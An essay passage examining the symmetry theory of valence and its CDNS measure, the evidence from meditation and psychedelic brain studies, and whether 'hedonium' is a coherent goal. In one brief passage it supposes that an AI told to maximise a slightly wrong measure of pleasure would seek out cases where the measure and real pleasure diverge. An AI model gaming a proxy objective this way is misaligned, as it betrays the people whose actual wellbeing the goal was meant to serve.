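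In his 2020 talk, Gómez Emilsson described a clean signal at 5.6 Hz (cycles per second) with its harmonic at 11.23 Hz, and said this would be very surprising without the symmetry theory. Those figures come from one person, who was deliberately inducing a seizure-like state as part of an exercise in building up energy. Any exactly repeating waveform other than a sine wave contains multiples of its basic frequency. A steady train of spikes will therefore have harmonics without several brain rhythms being in tune, whether the person feels wonderful or terrible.

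The study also can't show whether the spikes are linked to pleasure. People whose spikes occurred spontaneously noticed no particular change in their experience. Dennison did not rely on the meditators' own reports of which jhāna they were in, because an earlier pilot study had found no clear EEG signature for each jhāna. The study had no separate control group.

In a commentary on *The Human Default Consciousness and Its Disruption*, Fell, von Wrede and Cox (2019), epilepsy researchers at the University of Bonn, thought the seizure-like examples probably came from muscles or equipment. They also pointed out that Dennison had recorded the meditators at rest but had not compared those recordings with the ones made during meditation, so the unusual waves might have had nothing to do with jhāna. In *Response*, Dennison (2020) accepted that muscle activity was a problem during the jerking phase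 of the deliberate episodes, but maintained that the example with the 5.6 Hz signal clearly showed cortical activity. Even if that is right, unusual brain activity in some meditators doesn't show whether harmony made anyone feel good.

### The request for a simple experiment

By late 2019 Johnson gave the symmetry theory about an 80% chance of being true and hoped that new research partnerships would confirm or refute it within a year. When challenged, he called the figure "perhaps a bit glib" and gave separate estimates: 80% or more for qualia formalism, 95% for the symmetry theory if formalism was true, and 70% for the CDNS being a good proxy in humans. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 53% chance that all three were true (0.80 × 0.95 × 0.70). He also said that the best existing method for predicting people's reported valence from brain scans explained about 16% of the variation,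 and he expected to do much better.

The Qualia Research Institute planned to apply the CDNS to scans of people on MDMA in 2021 and to publish a paper arguing for the theory. It also wanted to build a "valence meter". That year Johnson posted a summary on a forum for effective altruists, in which he asserted that dissonance in the brain and suffering always occur together. A doctoral student in neuroscience replied that this should be easy to check by scanning people while they do things that make them suffer or feel at peace, and seeing whether the CDNS changes. The student offered to reconsider if it did.

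The student also asked why harmony between brain areas with different jobs should feel good, since out-of-step activity helps the brain keep similar memories apart. Johnson answered that disharmony is taxing for the brain and that "dissonant systems shake themselves apart". This could explain why brains avoid disharmony, but not why disharmony should feel bad.

Johnson had no peer-reviewed result. He said that QRI was short of money and was working with jhāna and MDMA data. He described the first results as fairly promising and hoped to have a paper under review within six months. The student suggested EEG as a cheaper method. Johnson replied that EEG could not locate the sources of brain activity precisely enough, although he and Gómez Emilsson had both cited EEG results as support for the theory.

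The student was asking for the most basic test of a claim that Johnson had stated without qualification. Brain imaging is slow, and some of QRI's analyses had each taken more than a week of computing, but by December 2026 nobody had published any comparison of CDNS scores with people's reports of pleasure or suffering, on MDMA or otherwise. QRI still uses the idea in its theoretical work. *QRI Presents* links it to a model in which the psychedelic DMT creates competing clusters of synchrony, while 5-MeO-DMT synchronizes the whole system.

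### What other researchers have found

Independent studies have produced relevant evidence but haven't settled the question. In *N,N-dimethyltryptamine effects on connectome harmonics, subjective experience and comparative psychedelic experiences*, Vohryzek, Luppi and colleagues found that DMT increases the variety of harmonics in brain activity, as LSD, psilocybin and ketamine do. Changes in the harmonics also tracked how intense the experience was from moment to moment. This is good evidence that connectome harmonics carry information about experience, but it doesn't show that they measure valence, because a terrifying trip can be as intense as a blissful one.

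In *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*, Yang, Potash and colleagues (2025) scanned 20 experienced meditators as the meditators moved through eight jhānas. They used fMRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. For comparison, the meditators also counted down from 10,000 in fives and recalled the past week. Average harmonic power was lower in jhāna than in these tasks, falling from the first jhāna to the fifth and then recovering. Neither power nor a related measure, energy, was associated with how much bliss, contentment or equanimity the meditators reported.

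Yang and colleagues measured how strong the harmonics were, not whether they clashed, so their result doesn't refute the CDNS, but it does make a high score harder to reach. Halving every power in the toy case would halve the consonance from 4 to 2, so for jhāna to score as more consonant than counting backwards, the clashes would have to shrink by more than the total. The result also differs from an earlier study of a single meditator and from the psychedelic studies, which found more harmonic activity. Yang and colleagues suggest that the choice of patterns may partly explain the difference. They used up to 200 based on the shape of the cortex, while the psychedelic studies used up to 10,000 based on its wiring. If that choice can change the direction of a result, anyone testing the CDNS should fix it in advance.

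Two other studies each followed one meditator. Potash et al., in *Integrated Phenomenology and Brain Connectivity Demonstrate Changes in Nonlinear Processing* (2025), analysed 29 EEG sessions and found that non-oscillatory activity distinguished jhāna better than oscillations did. This is mildly awkward for a theory that locates pleasure in the harmony of rhythms, though the study did not measure valence. *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation* interprets its fMRI and EEG results as evidence that the meditator was stimulating the brain's reward system. If so, jhāna can't supply the missing half of the double dissociation, a case in which harmony feels good without help from the pleasure centres.

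### How far the scale extends

Gómez Emilsson and Percy (2023) surveyed people about pleasure and pain, but on a separate question. In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, they propose that the strongest human feelings are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest. A 0–10 happiness scale, read literally, allows a factor of only ten. They set out five predictions and tested two by asking 97 adults to compare their most painful and most pleasurable experiences with their second most painful and second most pleasurable. The answers tentatively supported the hypothesis.

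If they are right, a few extreme experiences could outweigh a great many mild ones. But the survey doesn't test whether pleasure is symmetry, because pleasure could vary a hundredfold, or much less, whether or not the two are identical. The method also assumes that people can remember two feelings and judge how many times stronger one was, which is hard to do.

### Checking a meter against what people say

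Researchers would have to check any valence meter against what people say or do, and Johnson accepts that both can differ from how people feel. Gómez Emilsson warns that people examining their own experience easily become confused or deceive themselves. He also describes the later jhānas as having very high valence even though people don't find them pleasant in the conventional sense.

Each of these points may be correct, but together they give the theory's defenders too much freedom to choose which reports count. If someone has a highly consonant brain state, a defender can accept a report of feeling wonderful but dismiss a report of feeling miserable as mistaken. Researchers could limit this freedom by deciding before a study which reports they will trust.

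A valence meter might earn trust the way thermometers did. People first judged temperature by touch, yet they now believe the thermometer when lukewarm water feels hot to a chilled hand. They came to trust thermometers because the readings agreed with ordinary judgements in clear cases, with one another, and with events such as water freezing. Tests of a valence meter could begin with cases that nobody disputes, such as a burn and a warm bath. Until the CDNS has passed tests of that kind, a mismatch between its score and what people say is a reason to doubt the score.

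## Would hedonium be a coherent thing to aim at?

In 2015, Johnson listed ways in which research on valence could help with advanced AI. The most ambitious concerned what such an AI should value. If pleasure is a core part of what people value, or ought to value, an exact definition of it would make it simpler to choose what the AI should maximise and to build that goal into it. More modestly, he suggested that before an AI carried out a large plan, people could ask how the plan would affect the pattern that corresponds to pleasure. If far less of the pattern would remain, the plan is probably bad.

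The modest use doesn't require pleasure to be the only thing that matters, and a rough definition might be good enough for it. Maximising needs a more accurate one. An AI told to maximise a slightly wrong measure would tend to find the cases where the measure differs from real pleasure, because those are often the easiest ways to get a high score.

If pleasure is the only goal, the ambitious use of the theory leads to hedonium. To aim at it, someone would need to know what counts as the most pleasure and what kind of matter can feel it, and they would need a reason to want it.

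### Is there a definite maximum?

Under the symmetry theory, the obvious candidate for hedonium is a perfectly symmetric experience. Johnson himself noticed that if integrated information theory (IIT) is right about consciousness, Φ falls very rapidly as symmetry rises, so the most pleasant system possible might be barely conscious. Jessica Taylor found this unsurprising, since a mind needs some complexity to represent a complicated situation.

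Johnson takes the moral weight of an experience to be the product of its valence, intensity and degree of consciousness. Suppose, for illustration, that intensity is fixed at 1, valence equals symmetry (s), which ranges from 0 to 1, and consciousness equals 1 − s.

| Symmetry (s) | Consciousness (1 − s) | Moral weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The best value is s = 0.5, and a maker who pushed symmetry to its limit would create no consciousness at all. The best value depends on how quickly consciousness falls as symmetry rises. If consciousness falls faster, as (1 − s)², the best value of s is about 0.33. If it stays high until symmetry is nearly perfect, as 1 − s¹⁰, the best value is about 0.79. Nobody knows the real curve, or whether there is one, since IIT may be wrong. So even someone who accepts the symmetry theory doesn't know how symmetric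 hedonium should be.

Evidence from meditation weakly suggests that the problem doesn't depend on IIT. Some advanced meditators report cessation, an event in which experience seems to stop altogether. In *How Mind Dust Becomes More Than Mind Dust*, Gómez Emilsson has "a strong hunch" that attention in this state is spread so evenly that nothing breaks the symmetry, which leaves an experience with no content except itself. If he is right, the most symmetric state a human can reach is one that people later find hard to distinguish from unconsciousness.

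The theory also doesn't yet specify whether valence is the number of symmetries an object has or the share of possible symmetries it has, and the two measures imply opposite designs for hedonium. Ten fully linked nodes have 3,628,800 symmetries, while two separate groups of five have 120 each. If valence is the number, one group of ten is vastly better than two groups of five, so hedonium should be a single enormous mind. If valence is the share, all three groups get the top score of 1, so the two small minds together contain twice as much pleasure as the large one, and hedonium should be many tiny minds.

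Taylor's example of a uniform rock also raises a practical problem, because an AI told to maximise symmetry in matter could make crystals. To maximise the symmetry of experiences instead, it would first have to work out which matter has experiences and where each experience begins and ends.

### Why QRI doubts that software could feel it

QRI thinks hedonium could not be made by copying a program across vast numbers of computers, which is how people often imagine it, because of a puzzle about what sets the boundaries of an experience.

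The binding problem is how the sights, sounds and moods of a moment combine into one experience. The boundary problem is why the combining stops where it does, since whatever unites the activity in one person's brain might also be expected to include the rest of the room. In *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, Gómez Emilsson and Percy (2023) propose that the boundary is explained by the topology of electromagnetic fields, meaning the features that survive bending and stretching, such as whether a loop is closed.

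A sheet of arrows shows how a field could have a boundary of its own. Nearly all the arrows point the same way until two whirls, turning in opposite directions, are added. The arrows around the whirls then rearrange, and in one region the lines they trace curl back on themselves and never leave. The arrangement of the arrows creates the region's edge, and the region disappears if the whirls cancel out. Gómez Emilsson thinks that a moment of experience is a pocket of this kind in a physical field.

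He prefers this to the popular idea that synchronised rhythms set the boundaries of an experience. Synchrony comes in degrees, so it gives no sharp boundary, whereas a loop is either closed or open. Relativity also implies that observers moving at different speeds can disagree about whether two distant events happen at the same time. Such structures can also have large physical effects. For example, when magnetic field lines above the Sun's surface reconnect, they can throw out trillions of kilograms of plasma.

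Gómez Emilsson (2022), in *Digital Sentience Requires Solving the Boundary Problem*, argues that ordinary computers don't use fields in this way. He compares two ways to find the shortest wire that connects three poles: calculating the answer, and dipping a model of the poles in soapy water so that the film pulls itself tight. The film settles as a whole. A computer can reach the same answer through many separate steps, but no part of it behaves like the film. In his view, evolution used unified experiences because they solve some problems efficiently in this way, and a machine without them has only "mind dust", specks of experience that never join up.

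Gómez Emilsson hasn't changed his mind as AI has improved. In *Expression, Support, and Perseverance* (Qualia Computing, 2026), he pictured a computer as having hundreds of tiny, simple moments of experience connected by complicated wiring, whereas a brain has a few large ones. He doesn't think the algorithms in current AI systems make use of experience. In *The "Actor Framework" for artificial consciousness* (2025), Percy, Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues, including Gómez Emilsson, note that GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test that year. On the field view, passing such a test gives little evidence about whether the machine feels anything.

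If this is right, a hedonium program would feel nothing, or would have at most the fragmentary experiences that Johnson allows for programs on standard hardware, even if it repeatedly reported bliss. Artificial hedonium would still be possible, but its makers would have to shape a physical field, which they could not do just by choosing the right software.

Functionalists have a strong reply, because Gómez Emilsson concedes that a digital computer could approximate what the field does, though inefficiently. A slow but accurate simulation of a person would then describe its joys in the same words as the original, apparently for the same reasons. Efficiency may explain why brains evolved to use fields, but not why the slow simulation should feel nothing.

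His own case against functionalism is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical system is running, whereas there is a fact about its physical state. Gómez Emilsson observes in *The Universal Plot* (2017) that many functionalists accept this and conclude that consciousness has no sharp boundaries either. That position is reasonable, but it is a problem for someone who wants to maximise pleasure. If there is no exact fact about how many minds a building full of computers contains, there may be no exact amount of pleasure in it to compare with the amount in another building.

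The field theory also doesn't fully explain how someone experiences the contents of a pocket together. A closed boundary separates the inside from the outside, but the field at each point inside still responds only to its immediate surroundings. Gómez Emilsson admits that the boundary alone is therefore not enough. He calls his latest attempt to solve the problem a "Hail Mary effort", so it would be premature to rule out digital hedonium on the basis of that attempt.

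### Happiness in name only

Even if programs can feel, a program can represent itself as happy without being happy. The EA Forum entry on hedonium refers readers to a 2015 argument about this by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety. He imagines a very simple program with a counter called "My_happiness" set to its maximum. The program endlessly repeats that it has ultimate happiness. If the English words "happiness" and "suffering" swapped meanings, the same program would be reporting ultimate suffering. Changing the meanings of words can't turn happiness into suffering, so the label isn't enough to make the program happy.

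Armstrong thinks that a real state of mind has to be grounded, meaning that the program's behaviour and structure leave only one sensible reading of its symbols. Suppose the bliss involves building on a happy memory. If someone relabelled "memory" as "spatula" throughout the code, an outsider should still be able to tell that the spatulas are memories. For that, the program must form, retrieve and use memories. A line of code that refers to a definition of memory stored elsewhere is not enough, because someone could change what is stored there.

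Copying makes the problem worse because an expectation should be able to turn out right or wrong, but in a program that runs identically a trillion times, each expectation is always right or always wrong. An agent would also be wrong to think it is free to explore if copies of itself already fill all the space. Armstrong ends up with varied, extremely happy agents that learn, make choices and deal with one another. He probably wouldn't object to a universe full of them, but he doubts that "hedonium" is a good name for it.

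One commenter replied that Armstrong had described what a mind needs in order to mean something, and that pleasure may need much less. An animal can presumably be as happy as a person without a concept of memory. Armstrong answered that hedonium would need more complexity than a human mind, because it would also need an environment rich enough to ground it. But that assumes pleasure has to be grounded the way beliefs are, which the commenter doubted. Armstrong's argument works against calling a program happy when the only evidence is its description of itself. It doesn't affect the symmetry theory, because relabelling an object doesn't change how symmetric it is.

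A writer who leans towards illusionism makes a more optimistic proposal. Illusionists accept that burns hurt, but deny that the hurt has the special private and indescribable nature it seems to have. On this view, pain is a set of physical processes and associated dispositions, just as being alive consists of growing, reproducing and so on, with no extra life force. If so, researchers who understood those processes could build a simple happy mind without wondering whether the real feeling was missing. The writer thinks illusionism is about 60% likely, is about 75% confident that some form of the project is worthwhile, and suggests starting with a small team.

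The proposal's author thinks only that happiness is good, other things being equal, and worth making if doing so takes few resources, so the proposal doesn't require anyone to fill the universe with hedonium. But the illusionist still has to decide which parts of pleasure matter. People in pain tend to curse, for example, but nobody thinks that the cursing is what makes pain bad. If the illusionist strips away too little, the result is an ordinary animal, and if too much, it is Armstrong's counter. A brain scan can't show where to stop, because that depends partly on what is valuable.

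### The case for wanting it

One advocate argues that hedonium is what people should want an aligned AI to bring about. The advocate claims that people who dislike hedonium have misunderstood their own preferences, and doesn't appeal to any moral truth beyond human wishes. A man choosing between two distant piles of money might pick the larger one, not realising that it is made up of $1 bills and the smaller one of $100 bills. He wants the more valuable pile but mistakes size for value. In the same way, people supposedly want happiness but mistake the things that usually accompany it, such as variety and human company, for happiness itself.

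The main example compares five seconds on a beach followed by five seconds at a waterfall with ten seconds on the beach, where every moment feels equally good. Most people prefer the first. The advocate suspects that they are imagining a little extra excitement when the scene changes, although the example includes none. Without that excitement, the two should be equally attractive. The advocate then considers a lifetime of staring at a blank wall in the greatest possible bliss, and judges it better than an ordinary, fairly happy life, at least if one ignores its effects on other people.

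This is a fair warning about how people imagine such cases, since it is hard to picture staring at a wall without also picturing boredom. But the advocate then tries to prove that the value of a life is just the sum of the valence of its moments. The advocate argues that a complete description of the experiences in a scenario leaves nothing out, so nothing else, including any interaction between the experiences, can make one scenario better than another.

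The conclusion doesn't follow, because variety is also a fact about the experiences. If each five-second scene gets 5 points and a change of scene adds 1, the beach followed by the waterfall scores 11, and the beach twice scores 10. Anyone with a complete list of the experiences could work out both totals. The premises don't settle whether people should care about the extra point.

Another problem with the advocate's definition of valence is that it only ranks moments, giving higher numbers to the ones people would rather relive. Suppose someone likes moment C best, then B, then A. The numbers 10, 2 and 1 fit that ranking, and so do 10, 9 and 1. A and C together total 11 either way, but two Bs total 4 with the first set and 18 with the second, so which pair has more pleasure depends on which set is used. Adding up pleasure requires knowing how much better one moment is than another, and preferences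 between single moments don't show that.

Taylor objects to optimising Johnson's measures of valence because Taylor values interestingness, which is closer to complexity than to simplicity. A related puzzle in neuroscience is that an agent that tries to avoid surprise might do best by sitting in a dark room forever, which few people would regard as success.

A hedonist can answer that interesting things are good because people enjoy them, and that the dark room is bad because it is dull. But Taylor doesn't have to show that the bliss in hedonium would be fake, because someone can believe it would feel better than anything in human history and still want a universe with discoveries in it. Even if Johnson is right about what pleasure is, it doesn't follow that nothing else is worth having.

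### What Gómez Emilsson wants

Gómez Emilsson has been more sympathetic to engineered bliss than most people, but the future he describes isn't uniform. In *Wireheading Done Right*, he defends wireheading, which means altering one's own reward system to be happy all the time (Gómez Emilsson, 2016). He thinks the usual methods fail. Drugs produce tolerance and withdrawal. Electrodes in the pleasure centres seem to avoid both, but mice that can trigger them neglect food and sleep, and some people also trigger them compulsively.

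His alternative is to rotate between three kinds of euphoria: a fast kind from stimulants or exercise, a slow kind from opioids or a hug, and a spiritual or philosophical kind. Experiencing one kind would temporarily dull its effect and make another easier to reach. His two imagined wireheads, Leona and Link, work energetically in the morning, have strange and creative experiences in the afternoon, and relax deeply at night. They never feel bad or compelled to stay in one state, and they keep learning. He wants future beings to be free to explore different states of consciousness, to be social, and to have practically unlimited positive valence, but uniform hedonium would provide only the last of these.

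Part of Gómez Emilsson's reason is competition. He fears what he calls pure replicators, intelligences that put everything into surviving and copying themselves and don't care about the valence of anyone's experiences, including their own. He describes the problem as a choice between systems that do the same job. Suppose one has an efficiency of 10 and a valence of −5, and another has an efficiency of 9 and a valence of +5. An agent that adds the two numbers picks the second system, 14 to 5, while a pure replicator looks only at efficiency and picks the first. If efficiency decides who survives, the replicators win, and the future could fill with suffering that nobody wanted.

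He writes that, in the luckiest case, pleasant states would also be the most efficient, and even replicators would produce bliss. But hedonium that only feels good could not compete or defend itself. It would need a protector, perhaps a single power strong enough to prevent all competition.

In 2026 he addressed hedonium by name, and Qualia Computing describes his position as agnostic. Hedonium may be the best expression of value, or the best might look more like a complex civilisation with many kinds of experience. One of his reasons is that people who master the jhānas, which are blissful meditative states, find that they could have pleasure all the time, yet they still value other things. He suggests that they may get used to the pleasure, or that the jhānas may weaken the craving that would make them want to stay. Neither explanation would show that the other things are better, because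 a person can stop wanting a state that is still just as good.

His other reason is that valuable experiences depend on other experiences to make them possible, and on things that feel nothing, such as chairs and computers, to keep those conditions stable. This is a good argument against converting everything into hedonium at once, because nothing would be left to power or repair it. It is a weaker argument for keeping a civilisation, because if unconscious machines could do the maintenance, someone who cared only about pleasure would keep them and replace the people with hedonium.
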